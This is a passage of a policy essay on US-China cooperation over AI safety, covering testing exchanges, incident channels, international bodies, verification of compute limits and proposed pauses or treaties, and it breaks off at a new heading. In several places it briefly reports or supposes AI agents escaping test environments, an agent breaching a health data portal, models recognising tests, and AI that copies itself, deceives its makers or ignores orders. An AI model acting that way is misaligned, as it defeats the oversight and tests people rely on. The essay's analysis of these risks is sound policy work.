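Bessent's proposal to exchange good practice on testing is more ambitious. It can mean showing the other side how to run a test without sharing the results. For example, the two countries could agree on how to measure whether an agent tries to leave its test environment, including how many attempts to allow and what counts as an escape. Each could then test its own models in private. Biological weapons tests are a poor candidate, since the questions can reveal what a weapon maker needs to know. Cyber tests fall in between, because a realistic practice network for testing agents can also be used to train them.

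American and British officials could examine Kimi K3 without asking Beijing, because Moonshot published the weights. Chinese officials cannot do the same with the best American models, because their developers keep the weights private. An exchange of test results would therefore give China more new information than America. Washington may see this as a reason to refuse, but it could also share selected results at little risk, since a score shows that a model is dangerous without showing how to build it.

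Abiri suggests that the official dialogue should next address what developers must do before releasing a system. This would connect the testing work to the incident channel. If both countries required a developer to keep logs, name an emergency contact and show that it could shut down its agents, the six-hour delay in the Chengdu example might shrink to minutes. Each government could impose these duties under its own law without inspecting the other's companies.

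### Safety institutes and unofficial dialogues

Several governments have set up institutes that could do this technical work. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024. Members have jointly tested the same models, including agents working in several languages, to find out why their results differ. China is not a member. In February 2025 Chinese universities and research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, but it is a looser group with no shared staff or testing programme like CAISI's in Washington.

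China's absence makes the network easier to run, because members can share more with allies than with a rival. It also means American and Chinese testers do not regularly compare methods. China is unlikely to become a full member while Washington regards Chinese models as a security threat. A joint exercise on one openly available model would be more realistic, since neither country would have to show the other anything it had not already published.

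Scientists have gone further than governments in unofficial, non-binding dialogues. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023 and brought together researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers. Participants called on governments to prepare for AI emergencies at a meeting in Venice later that year, and asked for verifiable red lines in Shanghai in July 2025.

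Six months after the Beijing meeting, experts working under China's internet regulator published the safety framework that warned of AI obtaining resources and copying itself. The dialogue may have influenced the framework, since it came first and some of its Chinese participants advise their government. But Chinese experts could also have learned about these dangers from published research, so we can't say the dialogue caused the change.

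Scientists who attend such meetings may also be unrepresentative, because people who fear that AI will escape human control are more likely to accept an invitation to discuss it. They may leave with an exaggerated idea of how many colleagues at home agree with them. Participants in an unofficial dialogue can find wording that both governments might accept, but they cannot show that either government will accept it. The dialogue is more useful when participants report to officials afterwards and include sceptics, security specialists and people who build the most advanced models.

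*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came from more than 100 participants, including Chinese and American researchers. It divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It also argues that competing companies and countries have a selfish interest in sharing some of this work, much as rival aircraft makers benefit from sharing information about crashes. The comparison works well for accidents that frighten every company's customers, but it is weaker when one country hopes that accidents will slow its rival down.

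### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can order a country to do anything. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

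A scientific panel could help the two rivals because neither would have to accept the other's account of the danger. If its members, including Chinese and American scientists, agreed that AI agents could escape certain kinds of test environment, a Chinese official could use the finding without appearing to repeat an American company's warning. But the panel must cover many subjects for nearly 200 countries, and its reports take months to write, so it cannot warn Beijing about an agent that has just escaped.

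China proposed another body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Premier Li Qiang presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help poorer countries gain access to AI. Many governments want such help much more than a debate about superintelligence, so the proposal could win China support regardless of its effect on safety. The United States has little reason to join an organisation based in its rival's largest city. VOA reports that Trump told the Shenzhen summit that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which makes joining even less likely.

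In November, the United States signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries. A Chinese spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded that nobody should form 封闭排他的小圈子 ("closed and exclusive small circles"), according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. China's complaint is understandable, but large groups also have disadvantages. An incident channel between two governments needs two duty officers and an agreed form, while one among 193 governments would reveal a software flaw to intelligence services around the world before the victim could repair it.

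Other countries still need a way to join. An OpenAI agent breached Australia's health data portal, but Australia would gain nothing from a channel that connected only Washington and Beijing. The two governments could start with their own channel and publish the form, so that other countries could use it in their own arrangements. Keeping these separate would limit sensitive details to the sender and the victim and avoid a long dispute over who should run a world organisation.

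### Whether the talks change anything

Critics of such meetings often complain that promises are easy to make and prove little. Game theory partly supports this complaint, since even a state that has decided to race will promise to pause in the hope of slowing its rival. Robert Aumann made this argument about the stag hunt game in 1990.

Each side also has a reason to exaggerate warnings about danger, since it gains when the other holds back. On this view, Gong Ke's distrust of American executives who call for a slowdown is sensible. But a warning, unlike a promise, does not require trust if the listener can check it. If an American lab reports that agents try to escape from a certain kind of test, a Chinese lab can run the same test on a Chinese model. This also answers Eric Xu's claim that Chinese labs cannot yet perceive the risks that American labs report, because shared test methods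 would let them look for those risks.

Talks can therefore change beliefs about accidents more easily than beliefs about intentions. In the models, changing beliefs about accidents could still turn a race into a stag hunt, as long as the shared tests show failures of control and not just impressive attacks.

The other complaint is that talks give the side that is behind time to catch up. But American companies can use the same months, so China gains only if the talks slow those companies or delay American restrictions. So far the talks appear to have done neither. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to an American estimate in The Straits Times' *China’s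 Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, such rentals had been on course to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027.

Beijing has reason to keep relations calm. The Straits Times reports that Xi wants stability before a leadership congress in 2027. On 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on several minerals used in chips, even though its commerce ministry had said that the new American rules broke the leaders' understandings. The extension looks like an attempt to buy time in the trade dispute. China could still be sincere about AI accidents, since a government that wants stability also has good reason to avoid a crisis over a runaway AI agent.

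Washington may be using the talks in a similar way. Chan told reporters before the summit that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. Trump may be overconfident, since he puts the lead at a year or more and most estimates put it at six to nine months. Correcting him might make him less willing to talk. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the current relationship allows, but still expects dialogue to help both governments understand the risks.

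An earlier agreement on hacking gives some idea of what to expect. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets through cyberattacks, and set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline. The security company FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The hotline may have helped for a while, or Chinese hackers may have become fewer and more careful for other reasons.

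The AI channel will be easier to judge once either government has used it. A notice would prove little unless it reported something the other side had missed, such as an escape, because only then could the sender have kept it secret.

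## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

A government can join an incident channel without letting anyone into its data centres. But it is unlikely to accept a limit on AI development unless it can check whether its rival is complying. That requires establishing who holds advanced chips, what the chips in large data centres are being used for, and whether there are any secret sites.

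*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, divides verification into four checks. Each state first declares its large data centres and what it has used them for. The other side then checks that the declared work took place, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres ran no other large jobs, and that there are no undeclared large data centres. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check. If inspectors had a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden training run in a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a secret site, a careful cheat would use a secret site and face a 30% risk of being caught, however much inspections of declared data centres improved.

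All four checks monitor chips because other inputs to AI are harder to track. Electricity has many uses, and a stolen algorithm takes up almost no space. Baker and colleagues cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. This threshold exempts small companies and home computers, but it can miss someone running a dangerous model on a small scale.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces the field of AI verification to a paper that researchers from companies, universities and think tanks published in 2020, a month before the release of GPT-3. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a plan for checking large training runs, in which chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, developers would keep records of how they made it, and governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could collect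 a large number in secret. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart surveyed verification methods in 2024 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their survey also covers how to check what finished models can do, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains.

### The methods compared

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they require. A state can photograph a rival's territory from space without asking, but it needs permission to enter a data centre. It also needs agreed rules about hardware before it can rely on chips that record their own work. The table below compares the main methods and gives rough judgements of their readiness.

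| Method | What it shows | What it misses | What the other side learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and supply records | Who owns advanced chips and where they are | What the chips do; smuggled and older chips | Size and location of data centres | Could start now for new chips |
| Satellite images and power data | Large buildings, cooling and electricity use | The work inside; small or disguised sites | Little that it could not already see | In use |
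| On-site inspection | Whether the equipment matches the declaration | Unknown sites; the software on the chips | Layout, staff and anything nearby | Methods exist, but require consent |
| Training records | How a developer made a declared model | Undeclared work; some forgeries | Model, code and data, unless protected | Needs research |
| Security features in chips | Which programs and data a chip has run | Chips that lack the features or have flaws | Potentially everything, unless protected | Partly available, but not secure enough |
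| Network taps and sensors | Traffic, power use and gaps in declared work | Jobs small enough to fit in the margin of error | Depends on the design | Needs development and mass production |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that employees know about | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Anything employees let slip | Could start quickly |
| National intelligence | Plans, purchases and hidden sites | Anything the spies fail to reach | Secrets far beyond the agreement | In use |

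### Finding the chips

Inspectors can check a chip register by sampling. If a country declares a million chips but has secretly moved 10,000 of them to another site, inspectors who ask to see 300 chips chosen at random from the register have a 95% chance of choosing at least one that is missing. If only 100 have been moved, the chance is about 3%. The chips also need identification marks that are hard to fake. Otherwise, the owner could show inspectors a different chip in place of a missing one.

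Chips already in use are harder to register than new ones. If Epoch AI is right about the scale of smuggling, an honest Chinese register would list many chips that American law was supposed to keep out. Beijing would probably want Washington to promise not to punish their owners and suppliers. Washington would need a way to check how many chips Chinese factories make.

A register reveals much less than a check on what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though these bases were obvious targets.

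Satellites can spot a large data centre by its construction work, cooling equipment and heat. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 150 megawatts and needs conspicuous power lines. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 15 megawatts and could pass for a factory. A state can also disguise a site or put it underground, so Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to better methods. The images are still useful because hiding a site costs more than building it openly and involves more contractors, any of whom might reveal it.

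Inspectors who visit a declared site can compare the chips with the register and install tamper-evident cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses such cameras at nuclear plants. It also examines a plant's design during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. But neither visual inspection nor satellite imagery can show what AI chips are computing.

### Checking what the chips do

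To prove how it trained a model, a developer can save copies of the model at regular intervals, together with the code and a record of which data it used when. An inspector picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training for them on trusted chips, and checks whether the copy saved at the start of each interval turns into the copy saved at the end. The results may differ slightly even if the developer is honest, and a dishonest one might forge records of training that never took place, so the inspector needs further tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this method as still needing research and development.

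Records of declared work cannot reveal undeclared work, so inspectors also have to compare the declared total with how much the chips were used. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If power readings suggest that the chips were busy throughout, but the declared work accounts for only 6.5 million chip-hours, the missing 0.7 million is enough to run about 970 chips all month. But power readings are imprecise. A 5% error amounts to only 500 chips in this data centre, but to 50,000 in a country with a million, which is enough for a very large secret project.

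*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would check compliance using cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It also suggests limiting the speed of the connections between chips, so that a data centre could run existing models but not train large new ones. Inspectors could then check the connections instead of reading what passes through them. However, the largest models also need many connected chips to answer questions, so a limit strict enough to prevent training might slow permitted work.

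#### Security features in chips

A chip could also keep a signed record of its own work. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, and that software could make it keep the record. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without either seeing the other's data. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of this technology, and the British AI Security Institute has used it to test a model in a pilot with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined.

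Anthropic had no reason to sabotage that pilot, but a state that wanted to cheat would have its engineers attack chips in its own buildings. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips would withstand such attacks. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a widely used Intel security chip that had been certified as highly secure. Many hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The United States would also have to trust Huawei's chips to report accurately on China, and China would have to do the same with Nvidia's chips in the United States.

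#### Devices beside the chips

Devices separate from the chips avoid some of these problems. The two sides could design simple network taps and power sensors together, and take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that such devices might take only several months of concentrated work to design, build and deploy, whereas new features inside chips would take years. Several months seems plausible for the first few data centres but much too optimistic for a whole country. Baker and colleagues warn that precise checks may require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. The most thorough taps would also require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

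Work published in 2026 gives more detailed designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would record a computing cluster's traffic for later checks, but the design is only schematic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes FlexHEG, a device that puts an extra processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. The processor keeps records of training and erases its secret keys if anyone breaks in. FlexHEG also still needs research and development. Baker and colleagues found that funders had granted $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024 and had announced a further $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025, which are tiny sums compared with the price of the chips.

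Some versions of these devices would stop a chip from working if its owner broke the rules. This would make cheating harder, but it would also worry the owner, because a rival that gained control of the mechanism could switch off the country's AI. Designers could reduce this risk by requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### What people reveal

A large AI project involves many people who might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini, and those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of 287 people had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 76%. For a carefully chosen team of 30, it would be 14%. AI may make such small teams more practical by taking over much of the research.

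Inspectors could encourage employees to report violations by offering rewards and anonymity, and could meet them regularly in person so that their employer could not easily silence them. But an engineer who exposed a secret state project could go to prison. This is a particular problem in China, where no independent court or newspaper would protect a whistleblower. Inspectors could also interview employees and compare their answers, though employees who had prepared well together might all tell the same lie.

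Baker and colleagues argue that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could each provide separate evidence, although they say it is unclear how effective any of them would be. Harack and colleagues think evidence from employees is too unreliable for an agreement to depend on it. Iraq's experience after the Gulf War suggests that they are right. Coe and Vaynman (2019) write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the world learned of most of Iraq's biological weapons programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel, an event inspectors could not have counted on.

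National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But a government may not want to publish its evidence, because doing so could expose the source and make the next violation harder to find. If it doesn't publish, other countries have to take its word that a violation occurred.

Several imperfect methods can work well together. If three methods each have a 40% chance of catching the same violation and fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 78%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a state determined to cheat can hide a site, intimidate its employees and falsify its records at once.

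### How likely inspectors must be to catch a cheat

Inspectors do not have to catch every violation. Let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if the other side catches it, and p the probability of detection in time. Compared with compliance, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. The state therefore does better to comply if

p > G / (G + L)

If a state's gain from undetected cheating (G) is 1 and its loss if caught (L) is 3, the probability of detection has to exceed 25% to deter it. With the same L, the threshold rises to about 57% if the state values the gain at 4, and falls to about 9% if it values the gain at 0.3. The same inspections could therefore deter a government that doubts the value of AGI and fail to deter one that expects AGI to decide the balance of power.

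The inspecting side has to guess the value of G. If Washington assumes that Beijing puts it at 4 when Beijing puts it at 1, Washington will demand checks with a 57% chance of success when 25% would have been enough. Beijing may see the extra demands as an excuse for spying. Washington could also underestimate G, for example if a dramatic advance in AI raised Beijing's estimate from 1 to 4. The old inspections would then no longer deter Beijing.

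A government that is sceptical about AGI is not always easier to deter, because it may think it has little to lose as well as little to gain. If the only penalty for cheating is that the race resumes, it may not mind much. If the gain from cheating (G) and the loss from being caught (L) are both a third as large, the required probability of detection stays the same. A penalty that matters to the state for other reasons, such as the loss of trade, would work better. The state also has to believe that the penalty would be imposed. If L falls from 3 to 1 because the state doubts that anyone would punish it, the required probability rises from 25% to 50%.

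The formula leaves out false alarms, which would be common when inspectors have to interpret power readings and network traffic. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is cheating, and that a check catches 80% of cheats but also raises a false alarm for 10% of honest states. If the alarm goes off, the chance that the rival is cheating is only 47%. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side first ask for an explanation, then investigate further, and demand a temporary shutdown of the suspect cluster only if doubts remain.

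#### Breakout time

Detection has to come early enough to be useful. Breakout time is how long a party needs to gain a decisive benefit from breaking an agreement. In nuclear diplomacy, it usually means the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb. The US government said that its 2015 agreement with Iran lengthened this from two or three months to about a year. Nobody can calculate breakout time as exactly for AI, because nobody knows which capability would be decisive. But it would be shorter for a state that had only stopped training, which could restart almost at once, than for one that had dismantled its clusters and would have to rebuild them first.

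Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing a violation each month. They then have a 27% chance of noticing it within three months, which is enough to deter the state that puts G at 1. To deter the state that puts G at 4, breakout has to take at least a little over eight months. If the other side needs another two months to confirm the violation and respond, breakout has to take two months longer in both cases.

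How fast people expect AI to progress affects which checks they find acceptable. Someone who expects slow progress might be satisfied with inspections every few months. Someone who expects a sudden leap, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did, would want continuous monitoring and might still worry that the warning would come too late.

### Why an honest state may refuse inspections

Inspections can endanger the state that allows them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly arm and another wants to be sure it does not. An agreement has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain by breaking the agreement and using what it learned to attack or to win the arms race. Deterring cheating can require more access than the inspected state can safely give, and then no agreement is possible. If inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether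 that state was arming, the two could always reach an agreement, because it could open everything to inspection.

Suppose a state can safely allow checks that have a 30% chance of catching a violation, but more access would reveal too much. If the state would lose 3 units by being caught, an agreement can work when it expects to gain 1 unit from an undetected violation, but not when it expects to gain 4. So if a government comes to expect more from AGI, an agreement can become impossible even if inspections are no more dangerous than before.

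Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war. Rivals have had more success limiting weapons that are easy to see from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces.

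Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, which makes an agreement look easier to reach than it would be for AI. But it also suggests that inspections are less dangerous when fewer other secrets are nearby. A commercial data centre serving only ordinary customers has few military secrets, while one that also works for an intelligence agency may have many. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment. The danger also differs between countries. A country with a closed political system, such as China, has more to lose from any visit by foreigners, but American companies have more valuable models to protect.

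#### The arms control "dead zone"

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect cooperation over its military uses. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look so alike that inspectors have to examine them closely, and AI is so widespread in both sectors that doing so exposes many secrets. Inspectors at a nuclear power station, by contrast, learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

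One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognise, for example by running it on separate hardware or adding a mark that civilian systems lack. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they kept the missiles in underground silos and the space rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. A similar distinction could help check compliance with limits on AI weapons. It would help much less with a limit on AGI, because the most dangerous system might be a civilian one.

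#### Checking secrets without seeing them

Vaynman and Volpe's argument is strongest if inspectors have to see the secrets directly. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make such access unnecessary. Harack and colleagues' main proposal uses a neutral data centre that the two countries would build, inspect and guard together.

1. Devices in a company's own data centre produce a short code from the model, data and programs in use. The code reveals nothing about them, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them.
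2. The company sends the real model and data to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
3. Computers there check that they match the code, then run tests that both sides have approved or that the inspecting side has kept secret.
4. Only the result leaves the building, perhaps just "pass" or "fail".

If this worked, an American company could prove to China that a model obeyed the rules without handing it over, and a Chinese company could do the same for America. But nobody has built such a data centre. Both governments would have to trust its chips and software, and each would expect the other's best hackers to attack it. It also wouldn't help find secret sites. Inspectors looking for those may still have to enter military bases, where Coe and Vaynman's problem is worst.

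Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect checks on AI weapons to remain limited even then. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses only whether verification methods are technically feasible. Legal, commercial or sovereignty problems could still make a feasible method unacceptable to the United States or China.

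### Better algorithms and smaller clusters

Most of these methods assume that a dangerous AI project needs many chips, which becomes less true as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from language models of the previous decade or so, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a likely range of five to fourteen months. If a dangerous project needs 10,000 chips today, it would need about 440 in three years at that rate. It would need about 1,700 at the slow end of the range and fewer than 70 at the fast end. Faster chips would reduce these numbers further.

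A site with 440 chips uses less than a megawatt of power, so a satellite would be unlikely to spot it. If those chips were missing from a register of a million, the sample of 300 described earlier would have a 12% chance of revealing the gap. To get back to 95%, inspectors would have to check about 6,800 chips.

A small secret project might not benefit this much. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the measured improvement came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. But AI that does AI research could make algorithms improve faster than they have so far. Both estimates describe past language models, so they are an uncertain guide to how much compute AGI would need.

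Baker and colleagues accept that checks on chips probably cannot keep any given capability out of reach forever. They suggest that governments concentrate on the most advanced systems, so that they can understand each new danger and prepare defences before it spreads. This is a sensible aim for an agreement on testing, but it is less helpful for a pause meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, because there may be no adequate defence to prepare.

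A pause could last longer if governments also limited chip production and the large experiments that lead to better algorithms. Baker and colleagues mention both options but consider them costly. Governments could also inspect smaller data centres. Harack and colleagues designed their scheme assuming that algorithms may improve rapidly and that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres. But these inspections would involve many more businesses and might have to cover the most powerful gaming chips, which are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

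Suppose inspectors can reliably find a secret cluster only if it has at least 1,000 chips, and a dangerous project now needs 10,000. Unless inspectors got better at finding small clusters, the checks would stop being adequate after about 27 months at Ho and colleagues' central estimate, or after 17 to 47 months across their range.

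## Kinds of agreement and the rival beliefs each one needs

Chip checks that work for only two or three years may be enough for a short pause, but not for a decades-long ban. What a rival needs to believe also depends on how much an agreement would make it give up. Signing an agreement and staying in it are separate decisions, because a government's beliefs about AGI may change after it signs.

Suppose a sceptical government thinks there is only a 5% chance that AI will ever become extremely powerful, and promises to pause if it does. If it would lose 10 units by pausing, the promise loses it 0.5 on average, so it will sign in return for trade benefits worth 1. If AI does become that powerful, the government loses the full 10 by pausing and the benefits are still worth 1, so the government that was easiest to sign up may be the first to leave.

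### Bans on particular uses

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is about the least that two governments can agree on. Each government leaves the decision to launch to humans and may otherwise build whatever AI it likes. The rule always applies, without a triggering event. Compliance would be hard to check because a violation would be software deep inside a command system. The statement sets no penalty, and either government could drop it without notice.

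A treaty can make such a ban firmer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent. The protocol bans members from using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently, but it doesn't ban testing them.

A rival can sign a ban on a particular use of AI whether it thinks AGI is two years away or impossible. It only has to believe that the banned use would gain it little, or that it would suffer more from the other side's use than it would gain from its own. One of these is probably true of letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, but less likely to be true of AI that picks targets for drones, because such systems could win battles.

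### Red lines for dangerous capabilities

A red line forbids an AI capability, whatever its intended use. Under the lines that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024, for example, governments would stop their companies from building AI that copies itself without human approval. If a test showed that a model had the forbidden capability, its developer would have to shut it down and the government would have to tell its rival. Each government would need to trust the other's tests, which is difficult when models can recognise that someone is testing them. The rival could penalise the developer by keeping its products out of the rival's market. A state that already had a forbidden model could leave the agreement and start using the model the same day.

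MIRI's draft limits compute instead. Its writers would prefer to limit capabilities, but they say nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. By the time a test finds a dangerous ability, the model already exists and somebody could steal it.

A rival will accept a red line on an AI capability only if it believes the capability endangers whoever has it. No state gains from an AI that ignores its orders, so even a state racing to build AGI could accept a red line against such systems. A red line against AI that finds software flaws would be harder to agree on, because both countries' intelligence services want that capability.

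Automated AI research is a harder case. A note in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that international projects should limit only the most dangerous capabilities, particularly the ability to do AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting. Its author is unsure whether this is technically possible. A government that fears runaway acceleration would want such a limit, but one that hopes to win by accelerating would refuse it. Companies would probably object too, including Zhipu, which wants its next model to train itself.

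### Coordinated slowing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. According to Roussel and colleagues, more than 30,000 people signed it. But the letter did not bind any government, and no leading laboratory announced a pause.

In a note for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a shorter pause with a defined trigger. A panel of experts would use AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic statistics to decide when an intelligence explosion had begun. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier development for one month at that point and to hold an international convention. Delegates would draft treaties on AI, new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space, the rights of digital beings and the protection of democracy once machines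 can replace soldiers and police.

China and other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal models. The main penalty for a country that kept developing AI would be losing its seat. The pause would end after a month unless the convention extended it. MacAskill expects the United States to keep the final say, much as it wrote most of the United Nations Charter.

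MacAskill thinks the United States would risk little by stopping for a month, because it should be more than a month ahead. But if AI has made American research five times faster by then, the pause would give up five ordinary months of progress, more than half of a nine-month lead. The loss matters only if China keeps going, so inspectors would need to have their equipment in place before the trigger. He accepts that the plan wouldn't help if AI took off within days or weeks.

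To take part, China would have to believe that a say in the treaties is worth more than a month of catching up. A sceptical government would give up almost nothing by promising to attend. A reader who commented on the proposal likewise observed that some countries might offer larger concessions because they expected never to have to honour them. The reader also worried that the panel might declare an intelligence explosion merely because AI had passed a benchmark. A government that had signed as a sceptic could then dismiss the declaration as an American trick.

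#### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends, but does not predict, a much longer slowdown called Plan A, in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, in which the two countries regulate frontier AI together so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners.

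According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, a blogger's digest, every country would first declare its computing infrastructure. The whole world would then pause new training runs, probably by letting data centres run only existing models. Training would resume after long negotiations.

The AI Futures Project rejects a permanent pause, which it calls Plan S. As hardlyworking1 explains, it expects such a pause to collapse within years or decades, perhaps when relations between the countries are even worse. A long pause also gives a secret project more time to succeed. Plan A reduces the danger from secret projects by letting the world's stock of chips grow. If a state hides 100,000 chips when the world has 10 million, the hidden chips are 1% of the total. After a hundredfold increase in declared chips, that share falls to 0.01%.

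But more chips would make an open breakdown worse. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that total compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal failed in 2033, both countries could resume research with a hundred times the compute, so an intelligence explosion would be much faster than if they had never paused. The choice depends on whether secret cheating or open collapse is more likely. Between the United States and China, open collapse seems at least as likely, since either president could end the deal by announcing a withdrawal.

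Plan A needs a rival that believes superintelligence could arrive soon and that rushing to it would be dangerous. That fear also has to last, because the temptation to break the deal grows with the stock of chips. A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence could still want a use ban or a trade concession, so a reader commenting on the announcement went too far in arguing that such a government has no reason to make any deal with China. But the objection is fair when applied to Plan A.

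### A cap or a halt

Proposals for a worldwide limit on training go back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft of November 2025 is far more detailed. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a new model. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much.
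- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country can refuse.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without permission.
- Developers may not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small owner could not easily break the ban.

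The draft also restricts research on better AI chips and research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, since better algorithms would steadily weaken a limit on compute. It exempts specialised work such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could add other members. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's request, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Soviet Union had the same protection under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft partly compensates by letting each country gather its own intelligence, but the veto is a serious weakness in a treaty meant for governments that don't trust each other.

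Penalties would begin with extra monitoring, the surrender of chips and economic sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb a project that it credibly believed was aiming at superintelligence, and the others would promise not to retaliate. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would still face attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

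The halt would last until researchers had a long record of solving problems of AI control, which could take decades. A rival would have to believe that losing control would be far worse than winning would be good, and its later leaders would have to agree. MIRI's writers argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify a halt, but they concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025. In the simplest model of the race, a 10% chance is enough only if a state thinks a catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. A government might also support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment, but would then have less reason to accept a ban on every attempt to build superintelligence.

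### A joint project

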